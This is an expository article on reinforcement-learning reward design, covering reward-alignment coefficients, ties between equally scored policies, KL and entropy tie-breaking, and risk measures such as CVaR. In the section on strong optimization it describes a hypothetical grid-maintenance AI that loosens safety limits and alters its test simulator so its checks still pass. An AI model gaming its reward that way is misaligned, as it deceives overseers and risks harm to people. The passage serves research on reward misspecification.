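In one example, a car can drive safely for a return of 10, stay parked for 0, crash for −50, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing. The gamble has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rather stay parked. The reward orders the other five pairs of options as people would. Agreement between the two rankings can be measured by subtracting the number of mismatched pairs from the number of matching pairs and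 dividing by the total, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

If the reward had tied the gamble with staying parked, the coefficient would have been 5/√30, or about 0.91. The coefficient therefore penalizes failing to rank two options much less than ranking them wrongly. That is reasonable for judging the reward on a fixed list of options, but by the mixing argument, a small change to one option could turn the tie into an error.

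The result also depends on which options the person compares. Without the gamble, the reward's ranking matches the person's, with driving safely best and crashing worst, so the coefficient is 1. No comparison of single runs would reveal the car reward's problem with risk. Similarly, comparing couriers that all keep to the path would not reveal the missing penalty for crushed flowers.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw each reward's coefficient. But the preferences used to compute the coefficient came from the task metric, which designers often don't have.

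In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. Six of them saw the coefficient, computed from one researcher's preferences between 148 pairs of video clips. Their rewards produced agents that landed on the pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the other five participants. With such small groups, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Participants still adjusted the weights more than 40 times on average, so the researchers also developed a way to train a reward directly on the preferences.

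The number of comparisons needed seems to depend heavily on the task. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 runs closely matched those from 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which studied a racing game, found that the coefficient did not reliably predict which trained agents would be preferred until the set of comparisons was large enough. Its main experiments collected at most 40 comparisons, which was probably too few.

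Collecting runs to compare can be expensive or dangerous, for instance when the agent controls insulin doses. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that uses imagined runs instead. A dialogue between two language models about the task first produces a short list of measurable quantities, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. A person or another model then judges, for example, whether few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown would be better than more cases under a looser one. These judgments determine the weight of each quantity in the reward.

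When a language model was asked to write the reward outright, even a very detailed description, written by another model that had read the true reward's code, often led to a reward no better aligned than one written without any description. In traffic control, direct prompting worked perfectly when the goal was only to maximize average speed, but it did badly when the goal also included safe distances between cars.

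Learning from imagined runs usually did better. On an insulin task that put health first, it reached a coefficient of 0.84 from the same detailed description. But when a language model supplied the preferences, neither method came close on the pandemic and traffic goals that balanced competing aims. It is unclear how well people would judge the imagined runs, since no human has labeled them yet and some might be physically impossible.

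### When optimization becomes too strong

An error in a reward may do little harm until an agent is capable enough to exploit it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) gives the example of an AI system that maintains a power grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and whether the software passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The system can reduce them by loosening the limits, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This policy earns more reward than careful maintenance but risks a catastrophic blackout.

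A less capable system probably couldn't do this. If it did nothing, the grid would continue as before, and if it changed code at random, few of its changes would be accepted.

They base their definition of catastrophe on this contrast. The first reference point is the best true value an agent can expect when it knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. The second, which is much lower in the cases they consider, is the true value a highly capable agent achieves by maximizing a reward unrelated to the true one. Performance is catastrophic if its true value falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

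They then ask how much information about the true reward the designer must supply to keep a very capable agent above the threshold. Their lower bound, in bits, is the product of two factors. One increases as safe outcomes become rarer. The other is 1 divided by the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The second factor reflects the need for backup plans, because the designer has to identify many safe outcomes if any particular one is probably out of reach.

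Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, and pursuing an unrelated reward yields about 0.001, including an allowance for its spread. The first factor is then about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome can be reached one time in a million, the designer must supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger in practice. Specifying one complete record of a software system's future might take terabytes, and a backup plan might need millions or billions of such records. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

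The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences are related, since an operator who objects to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that the second factor stays just as large if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if a capable agent can nearly always reach some outcome in a broad group, such as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt," the second factor is close to 1 and the bound becomes small. The warning is strongest for tasks where acceptable outcomes are rare and hard to describe in general terms.

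### When a rough reward is good enough

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. For any nonzero amount of information about the true reward, some written reward containing that much information improves on acting without information if the agent optimizes it gently enough. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping the agent close to an earlier policy or by stopping training early.

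Early in training, a little optimization makes policies with higher written scores slightly more likely, so the average true score rises if those policies also tend to have higher true scores. This correlation may disappear among the unusual policies that stronger optimization finds, and the true score can then fall while the written score continues to rise. The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward and amount of optimization exist, but it doesn't specify when to stop optimizing.

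An agent can learn faster from a rough reward than from the exact one. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyzes a method in which an agent imitates the actions from its own successful runs. If true successes are rare, a designer might count any run above a certain return as a success. For each state, the ratio of the gain from this looser criterion to the gain from the exact one is the product of two numbers. The first measures how much more strongly the choice of action affects the chance of success under the looser criterion. The second is the correlation between the advantages that the two criteria assign to each action. If the correlation is 0.8, the first number has to exceed 1.25 for the looser criterion to help more.

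This applies only to one round of improvement from the current policy. The correlation can change as the policy changes, so a criterion that helps improve a weak policy may misdirect the training of a stronger one.

Some extra rewards are safe however long training continues. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For the courier, Φ might increase as it gets closer to the office. Over an endless run, the added terms cancel except for the starting state's, so the total return changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping preserves the ranking of any two behaviors with the same distribution of starting states. It can therefore speed up learning without introducing a wrong ranking, but it leaves every existing tie unbroken, including the one over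 the flower beds.

A designer who can observe the agent and revise the reward has more room for error. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward while the agent works, so that the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Both approaches need someone to supply what the first version left out. The parcel company can add a penalty after flowers are crushed in the park, but a grid operator may not get a chance to correct the reward after a catastrophic blackout.

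## Why many policies share a score, and which one training returns

The parcel company's four couriers all scored 10. Ties like this arise because a policy can vary in many ways while its score is a single number, so a change that gains points in one place can offset another that loses them elsewhere.

### Counting the ties

A policy's occupancy measure lists how much time the policy spends on each pair of state and action, with later steps discounted:

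m(s, a) = Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

P is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. For the can-collecting robot, one entry is the discounted number of times it searches while its battery is high. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that pair and adding up the results gives the score:

J(π) = Σ r(s, a) m(s, a)

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses this formula to split the calculation into two steps. The first step, computing the occupancy measure, can be very complicated because it depends on everything the environment might do. The second step computes the score from the occupancy measure with a weighted sum. The score is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, so a policy whose occupancy measure is halfway between those of two others scores halfway between them.

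Suppose the robot that presses a red or a blue button in each of two rooms earns 1 point for blue and nothing for red, with no discounting. If it presses blue with probability p in the first room and q in the second, its expected score is p + q. Each policy is a point (p, q) in the unit square, and the policies that score 1 lie along a diagonal. The diagonal runs from always pressing blue then red to always pressing red then blue, and its midpoint is tossing a fair coin in each room. Only one policy scores 2 (always blue), and only one scores 0 (always red).

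Now take an environment with 10 reachable states and 4 actions. The occupancy measure has 40 entries, but a policy can't set them independently. The time it spends in a state has to match how often it arrives there, whether by starting there or by moving in:

Σ_a m(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) m(s, a)

μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Each state has one such equation. Ten equations on 40 numbers leave 30 of them free, so the possible occupancy measures form a 30-dimensional set. Counting the policy's own choices gives the same answer: in each state it has four probabilities that must add up to 1, which leaves three free, and 10 × 3 = 30.

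Fixing the score adds one more equation, so the policies that share that score form a 29-dimensional set, just as a flat cut through a three-dimensional loaf gives a two-dimensional slice. This holds for any score strictly between the lowest and the highest. At either extreme, the cut only touches the loaf's surface, and the set can be as small as a single policy.

With n states and k actions, the set of policies that share a score has n(k − 1) − 1 dimensions. Each further average that the policies must match removes only one dimension. If the company also requires policies to match on the share of parcels delivered and on average trip time, the set in the ten-state problem shrinks from 29 dimensions to 27.

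The count doesn't measure how much those differences matter. A robot that presses blue 51% of the time in one room and 49% in the other gets the same score as one that chooses by coin toss, but the difference between them wouldn't matter to anyone.

Other differences don't appear in the occupancy measure. Suppose one robot tosses a coin once to choose the color it presses in both rooms, while another tosses a coin separately in each room. Both press blue half the time in each room, so they have the same occupancy measure and score equally under every Markov reward. Alice, who wanted one press of each color, gets it half the time from the second robot and never from the first. The first robot has to remember its toss, so it isn't acting on the current room alone. Couriers A and D also share an occupancy measure, because they act identically and differ only in their parameters.

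### Ties at the optimum

The number of policies that tie for the highest possible score depends on how many actions are optimal in each state. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. An action is optimal in s if no other action there has a higher Q*.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for any reward, each state has a list of one or more optimal actions, and a policy is optimal if and only if it never uses an action outside those lists. All optimal policies share the same Q*, so they share the same lists. Conversely, any choice of lists is possible, because a designer can give a reward of 0 for the listed actions and −1 for the rest. This definition of optimality requires a policy to act well from every starting state. If only the score J(π) counts, an optimal policy can also take any action in states it never reaches, which matters if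 conditions change and it starts reaching them.

Any mixture of two optimal policies is also optimal. If two actions tie for best in each of 10 states, there are 2^10 = 1,024 optimal policies that never act at random, and infinitely many that do.

It also follows that no Markov reward can make a random policy the only optimal one. In Skalse and Abate's example, any reward that makes it optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability also makes "always rock" optimal. The owner of a security robot might want it to vary its route unpredictably, but if a reward makes the varied patrol optimal, a robot that takes one of those routes every night gets the same score.

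A reasonable objection is that exact ties at the optimum are fragile. Suppose all 40 rewards are drawn at random from a continuous range. Two policies with different occupancy measures m and m′ then tie only if Σ r(s, a)(m(s, a) − m′(s, a)) = 0, and a random draw satisfies that equation with probability zero. The ten-state problem has 4^10, or about a million, policies that never act at random, so there are finitely many pairs to compare, and with probability 1 a single occupancy measure is best.

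Designers choose simple rewards such as 0, 1 and −1 rather than random numbers, and they give many pairs of state and action the same reward, so different policies can tie for the best score. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a square five steps east and five steps north, it can take those ten steps in any order, which gives 252 equally good shortest routes. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one create even more ties. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) points out that if a question has at least two correct answers, infinitely many policies earn the maximum, including one that always gives the same correct answer and one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers.

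Adding a tiny random number to each reward would leave only one best route across the grid, but it would beat the others by a margin too small to measure. Courier B's returns have a standard deviation of 5, so its average over 200 runs is typically off by about 0.35. If A scored 10.1 instead of 10, the company would need about 10,000 runs of B for the gap to be twice the typical error.

Developers stop training when the budget runs out or the score stops rising, usually before the policy reaches the maximum score. The 29-dimensional count applies to scores below that maximum.

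### Near-optimal policies

The near-optimal set contains every policy whose score lies within a chosen margin ε of the best one:

J(π) ≥ J* − ε

J* is the highest possible score. Even if only one policy achieves it, the near-optimal set in the ten-state problem has all 30 dimensions for any ε above zero, because every sufficiently small change to the best policy keeps the score within ε of J*.

Some policies within the accepted range can be quite bad. Suppose the best possible courier scores an average of 10 per run and the company accepts any average above 9.89. A courier that behaves perfectly on 99 of every 100 runs and earns zero reward on the other averages 9.9, so it qualifies. On the failed run, it might wait at the gate with the parcel until someone collects it, or it might drive into a pond, and the written reward is zero either way.

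The idea comes from statistics, where Leo Breiman described in 2001 how very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) use "Rashomon set" for the models of a given type whose error falls below a threshold. The three models they trained to answer questions about photographs gave identical answers on most of the data but relied on different parts of the image.

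The set of near-optimal policies depends on the margin and on the type of model, so calling two policies "both near-optimal" doesn't mean much without stating the margin. A margin of 0.1 is strict for a courier that loses half a point a minute, but it would be far too loose if a policy could injure one pedestrian in a thousand runs and still fall within it.

### Different rewards, the same ordering

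Many different reward functions can also rank all policies in the same order. The best-known way to produce them is potential-based shaping, which adds a reward built from a number Φ assigned to each state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, as long as Φ is zero wherever a run ends.

The ten-state problem shows how the two kinds of redundancy are related. Its reward function consists of 40 numbers. The designer can choose any value of Φ for each of the ten states, and can multiply all the rewards by the same positive number, without changing the ordering of policies. These choices account for 11 of the 40 dimensions, leaving 29 that affect the ordering. The ten dimensions from shaping correspond to the ten equations for arriving and staying. Every policy satisfies those equations, so adding a multiple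 of one equation's coefficients to the reward shifts every policy's score by the same amount.

This makes it hard to infer a reward from behavior. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that if two rewards produce the same expert behavior, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. They add that the ambiguity is harmless when all the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same result in use.

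One of their transformations preserves every policy's score but can change how much the returns vary. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 point in both cases gives every policy the same score as a reward of 2 points in one case and nothing in the other, but only the second makes the returns vary. The two rewards are therefore interchangeable for someone who looks only at scores, but not for someone who cares about risk.

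Shaping doesn't break ties, but it can affect which of the tied policies an agent finds, because it changes what the agent learns first.

### What decides between tied policies

If two policies have the same score, some other feature of training determines which one it returns, and that feature may be trivial. Many programs pick the first action on a list when several have the same value, so on the open grid a robot whose list starts with "north" goes north five times and then east.

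The discount factor is another tie-breaker. If the only reward is an undiscounted 1 for reaching the goal, a robot that wanders for an hour before getting there ties with one that goes straight there. With a discount factor below 1, the direct robot scores higher. Discounting also separated the scores of couriers A and B, favoring the one that tips over.

Another factor is the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines a network's initial parameters and which actions the agent tries early on. Developers usually choose it arbitrarily.

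*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates on a large scale how much the seed can matter in supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples instead of rewards. A training procedure is underspecified, in the paper's terms, if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data from the same source. The first example is an epidemic, where early infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is 1 divided by the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with 5 infectious days gives growth of 0.1, and so does a rate of 0.2 with 10 days, so both fit the early data equally well. Under the standard equations, though, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 15% in the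 second.

In their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network called ResNet-50 to recognize objects in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The copies differed only in their seeds. The researchers tested each copy on ordinary photographs and on versions degraded in various ways.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
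|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The spread in accuracy across copies was about 24 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict which copies would handle pixelation best, so a developer who wanted that ability and picked the copy with the highest standard score would have been choosing more or less at random.

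Larger models didn't remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with 30 copies of a bigger network, all fine-tuned from one model pretrained on a much larger set of images. Accuracy rose to 55.5% on pixelated images and 46.2% on low-contrast ones. The spread across copies fell to 0.8 points for pixelation but rose to 1.9 for contrast.

The standard test did not distinguish between copies that handled pixelation well and copies that didn't. If it had rewarded the wrong thing, all 50 copies should have shown roughly the same defect. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, where the seed has an additional effect because an agent's early actions determine which experiences it learns from.

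### How a small lead grows

The initial policy can also affect which of several equally scored policies training returns. In many algorithms, an agent strengthens an action only when it tries that action and does better than average, so it strengthens common actions more often than rare ones.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a formula for this in a simplified setting, where the agent picks one outcome at a time and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. If p_i and p_j are the probabilities of two outcomes, then

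d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i A_i − p_j A_j

A_i is the reward for outcome i minus the current average reward. If outcomes i and j earn the same reward, A_i and A_j are equal. While that shared value is positive, the more likely outcome becomes even more likely relative to the other.

Suppose a question has two correct answers that earn 1, and the agent starts by giving them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.05. The other half of the time it gives a wrong answer, which earns 0. The ratio between the two correct answers starts at 9 to 1. Solving the equations shows that it grows to about 80 to 1 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, and to about 250 to 1 when they reach 0.1%. The agent gradually stops giving one of the correct answers because it was less common at the start.

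Sinha and colleagues describe this collapse as inevitable and exponential, which seems too strong in the tied case. The advantage of a correct answer over the average is the probability of a wrong one, so it shrinks as the agent improves, and the ratio of the more common correct answer to the rarer one grows ever more slowly. If training stops early, the rarer answer keeps some of its probability. But real training uses samples, and an answer with probability 0.05 is missing from about two in three batches of eight attempts. When it is missing, nothing reinforces it. Even two answers that start equally likely don't stay that way, because chance puts one ahead and its lead then tends to grow.

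Sinha and colleagues tested their account on a grid with four equally good regions. An agent trained with GRPO, an algorithm widely used to train language models, put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for acting randomly. They then divided each reward by an estimate of how often the agent reached that outcome, which cancels the advantage of outcomes it reaches often. The agent spread its probability over all four regions, and its distance from the target distribution fell by a factor of about nine. In a four-dimensional version of the grid, the distance fell by only about 30%.

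### Staying close to the starting policy

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one they started with. In a one-step problem, where a language model's whole answer can count as a single action, the agent then maximizes

E[r(a)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the new policy's actions. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

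*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help. Setting the derivative for each action equal to the same constant, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

log π*(a) = log π_ref(a) + r(a)/β + constant

and therefore

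π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to." The formula multiplies each action's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. If two answers both have a reward of 1 and start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, both get multiplied by exp(1/β), so their ratio stays at 9 to 1 for any β.

The same thing happens when there are also wrong answers. Suppose again that the two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, and the wrong ones share 0.5. A β of 0.2 multiplies both correct answers' probabilities by e^5, or about 148. After rescaling, they are 0.894 and 0.099, and the wrong answers share 0.007. The penalty breaks the tie between policies by selecting the one that keeps the correct answers in their original 9-to-1 ratio.

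An entropy bonus, by comparison, rewards the agent for spreading its probability evenly and has the same effect as a KL penalty toward a uniform policy. The following results all start from the same two tied answers.

| Training objective | Ratio of the two correct answers, starting at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Expected reward alone, followed by exact gradient | About 80 to 1 once wrong answers fall to 1%, and still rising |
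| Expected reward with a KL penalty | 9 to 1 |
| Expected reward with an entropy bonus | 1 to 1 |
| Reward divided by the answer's probability | 1 to 1 |

These ratios all earn the same reward, so the reward can't be used to choose between them. A ratio of 9 to 1 may be sensible if the starting model learned to give one answer more often because it is clearer. But the penalty preserves that ratio even if the model learned it only because the answer was more common on the internet.

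As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the reference policy with all the wrong answers removed. Dymetman shows that, of all fully correct policies, this one is closest to the reference in KL divergence. But when β is exactly zero, the penalty disappears and all fully correct policies tie again.

The formula also assumes that the agent can represent any distribution, and Dymetman argues that this makes the formula fragile in practice. In one of his examples, three of five possible answers are correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the original proportions among the correct answers. A second is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the penalized objective. A network that could represent the ideal policy would score higher than both, but if training can reach only imperfect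 approximations, a weak penalty favors accuracy at the expense of variety. The toy example can't show how often this happens in large models, so experiments are needed to find out.

### Small reward changes, large policy changes

A tie also lets a very small change in the reward completely change the optimal policy. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves this in a general setting, with language models in mind.

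Suppose courier A can pass a pond on either side, and both routes take 10 minutes. The left route passes a playground, which the company may never have thought about. Going left, going right and any random mixture of the two are all optimal. If the company adds 0.001 points for going left, always going left becomes the only optimal policy, while subtracting 0.001 instead makes always going right the only one.

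Xu's proof starts with a state in which two actions tie for optimal and raises the Q* value of one of them by a tiny amount ε. It then derives the reward function that produces the new values and shows that no reward has to change by more than (1 + γ)ε. However small ε is, the favored action is now the only optimal one. If the original policy chose evenly among ten tied actions, it would have to move 90% of its probability to the favored action to remain optimal.

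The values don't jump, because if no reward changes by more than δ, no Q* value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). So the company loses almost nothing under the written reward by keeping its old courier. The jump matters when the two routes differ in ways the reward leaves out.

Designers can use this sensitivity deliberately. Xu discusses a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that trains a language model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token (a word or piece of a word) by which its reasoning misses a requested length. The models learned to control the length of their reasoning and solved more problems than a baseline that cut the reasoning off. This is consistent with the penalty acting as a tie-breaker between long and short solutions. But missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, nearly a third of the reward for a correct answer, so the penalty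 isn't a very small change.

Xu also ran an experiment on a model with 72 billion parameters, trained with separate rewards for safety, human values and general tasks. A slight change to the safety reward led to large shifts in performance on several safety and values tests, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. Each comparison was between individual trained models, so variation between seeds could account for part of the difference. Xu's theorem is about exactly optimal policies, and it doesn't predict how much the result of an actual training run will change when the reward changes slightly. For example, an agent that has already settled on the right-hand route may keep taking it after a bonus of 0.001 is added for going left.

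An entropy bonus makes the policy change gradually, rather than abruptly, as the reward changes. If two actions are tied and the designer raises the value of one by 0.01, an agent without the bonus should switch to it entirely. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the probability of that action rises only from 50% to about 52.5%. The drawback is that the agent also keeps choosing worse actions some of the time. At the same weight, an action worth 0.1 less than the best one gets about 37% as much probability.

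A KL penalty smooths the change in the same way, but only if β is large enough. Raising the reward of one of two tied outputs by 0.01 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(0.01/β). This factor is about 1.1 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.001.

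## Risk: the same average with a different spread

Couriers A and B both have an average score of 10, but B tips over on one run in five and scores nothing on those runs. To choose between them, the company has to look at how their scores vary from run to run.

### Putting numbers on the spread

A policy's return distribution consists of all the returns the policy can produce, each with its probability. A's return is 10 with probability 1, while B's is 12.5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. A policy's score is the mean of its return distribution, and very different distributions can have the same mean.

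Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation in Distributional LQR*, give an example from control engineering. A controller keeps a quantity near zero while random disturbances push it around. The disturbances follow a bell curve, a flat distribution or one with two peaks, always with mean 0 and variance 1. The same controller is optimal in all three cases and has the same expected cost, but only the two-peaked disturbance produces a cost distribution with several peaks. The example varies the disturbances rather than the policy, but it shows that cost distributions with the same average can have different shapes.

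The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. For B it is 0.8 × 2.5² + 0.2 × 10² = 25, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 5. Both are 0 for A. Variance counts unusually good runs the same way as unusually bad ones, which is odd if the company only minds the bad ones.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share α of runs. Banking regulators rely on it, as Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. With α = 0.2, A's CVaR is 10 and B's is 0, because B's worst fifth consists entirely of failures. With α = 0.5, B's CVaR rises to 7.5 because its worst half also includes some successes, and with α = 1, CVaR equals the mean.

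The *entropic objective* replaces the score with

(1/β) log E[e^(βG)]

where G is the return and β sets the attitude to risk. A negative β makes low returns weigh more heavily, and a positive β favors a gamble. For small β, the formula is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance, as Granados and Pacheco (2026) explain in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*. At β = −0.1, B's value is 8.46, so a company with this attitude would be indifferent between B and a courier that earned 8.46 every time.

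| Measure | Courier A | Courier B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (the score) | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 5 |
| CVaR, worst fifth of runs | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst half of runs | 10 | 7.5 |
| Entropic objective, β = −0.1 | 10 | 8.46 |
| Entropic objective, β = 0.1 | 10 | 10.96 |

These measures can rank other couriers differently. If B's shortcut scored 100 points whenever it worked, B's mean would be 80, but the average of its worst fifth would still be 0. A company that chooses a risk measure therefore adds to its description of the task.

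### Tossing one coin or ten

A and B take different routes, so the company could give them different scores by adjusting the reward for each route. In a simpler case, no such adjustment is possible. An agent spends ten steps in a single state. At each step it can take an action with reward 1 or an action with reward 0, and rewards are not discounted. One policy tosses a coin at the start to choose an action and repeats that action for all ten steps. Another tosses the coin again before every step.

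Two policies can both average a reward of 5 but differ in spread. For example, one policy earns either 10 or 0, each half the time, so its variance is 25. The other earns the number of heads in ten fair coin tosses, so its variance is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Over the worst fifth of its runs, the first policy averages 0, while the second averages about 2.8.

Both policies take each action five times on average. They share an occupancy measure, as the button-pressing robots that tossed one coin or two did. They therefore have the same expected return under every Markov reward on that state. A third policy, which alternates between the two actions, also has the same expected return, but its action counts have no variance.

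None of these policies is good, since always taking the rewarded action would return 10. But the example shows that no choice of rewards for those actions can make the score reflect whether good steps tend to fall in the same run. This affects the variance, but the score only adds up the average reward at each step.

### Can another reward express a dislike of risk?

Economists usually describe a dislike of risk with a concave utility function, one that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. Suppose one policy earns 5 for certain, and another has a 50% chance of earning 11 and otherwise earns nothing. The gamble has the higher mean, 5.5, but its expected utility is half of √11, or about 1.66, while the certain 5 has a utility of √5, or about 2.24. A designer who values returns by their square root therefore prefers the certain 5, and this preference still satisfies the independence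 axiom.

It would be convenient to write this attitude into the reward. Given a reward with return G₁, the designer would look for a second reward whose return G₂ is the square root of G₁ on every run, and then train an ordinary agent on it. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible. If the discount γ is at least 0.5, and two Markov rewards order all trajectories in the same way, then

G₁ = b·G₂ + a

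for some constant a and some positive constant b. Rescaling the returns and shifting them are the only changes available, and neither alters the attitude to risk. This rules out the standard risk-averse utilities: exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic.

For example, suppose γ = 0.5, so the steps of an endless run have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, adding up to 2. Suppose also that three actions give rewards of 0, 1 and 4. A run that always takes the middle action has a return of 2. A run that gets 4 on the second step and 0 on every other step also has a return of 4 × 1/2 = 2. A second reward function that orders runs in the same way must also give these two runs equal returns. If it assigns x, y and z to the three actions, then 2y = 1.5x + 0.5z, so y is a quarter of the way from x to z, just as 1 is a quarter of the way from 0 to 4.

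The same argument fixes the reward of any other action. A run can take the best action on some steps and the worst on the rest, and the choice of steps can give the best action any share of the total weight, much as binary digits can represent any number. For any action in between, some such mixture ties with repeating that action forever. The new rewards must therefore be the old ones, rescaled and shifted.

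Taking the square root of each step's reward doesn't work either. The three actions would then earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so the steady run would return 2 and the uneven run would return 1, although the designer values them equally. The designer wanted to discourage totals that vary between runs, but this change penalizes rewards that vary within a run.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs its lower limit on γ, but some limit is necessary. At γ = 0.1, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 work like decimal digits, so changing the 3 to a 2 keeps all runs in the same order, even though the new rewards are not a rescaling of the old ones. This hardly matters in practice, because designers typically choose a γ of 0.9 or more.

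The assumption of a single discount for every step matters more. The *Markov Reward Theorem* of Bowling and colleagues lets the discount vary from step to step, and the exponential utility then fits if the original returns are undiscounted. Take u(G) = 1 − e^(−G/10), which ranks policies exactly as the entropic objective with β = −0.1 does. If a step pays r and the rest of the run returns G, then

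u(r + G) = (1 − e^(−r/10)) + e^(−r/10) u(G)

As long as r is never negative, this has the form the theorem requires, with a step reward of 1 − e^(−r/10) and a discount of e^(−r/10). The square root and the logarithm cannot be written in this form.

### Runs that reveal their own past

The theorem also covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that a particular environment rules out. If only the possible sequences count, a risk-averse reward may exist. One exists for the parcel company because each run contains at most one reward, given on arrival, and the company can replace that reward with its square root. A then scores √10, or about 3.16, and B scores 0.8 × √12.5, or about 2.83, so the two no longer tie and A ranks higher.

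Skalse and Abate describe a more general exception: tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. The current state then determines the full history, so a designer can choose new rewards that make the return any function of the original return. But choosing those rewards requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same rewards would produce different behavior in another environment. Skalse and Abate consider this contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, in which an agent should be able to pursue a task in an unknown environment.

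If a run covered a whole day of deliveries, the company's simple fix would fail, because the value of a gamble would depend on the points already earned. Suppose the courier can take a certain 4 points or a 50% chance of 10, and the company values the day's total by its square root. With nothing earned, the certain option is worth 2 and the gamble about 1.58. With 90 points earned, the certain option is worth about 9.70 and the gamble about 9.74. The best choice changes from the certain option to the gamble, even though the courier is in the same place with the same options.

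An obvious answer is to add the past reward to the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study this approach in depth. They call the added quantity the *stock* and update it after each reward r by

new stock = (old stock + r) / γ

The stock is a running total of past rewards, divided by γ at each step if rewards are discounted, so that past rewards stay on the same scale as future ones. For many risk-sensitive objectives, including expected utilities and CVaR, a policy can be optimal using only the current state and the stock.

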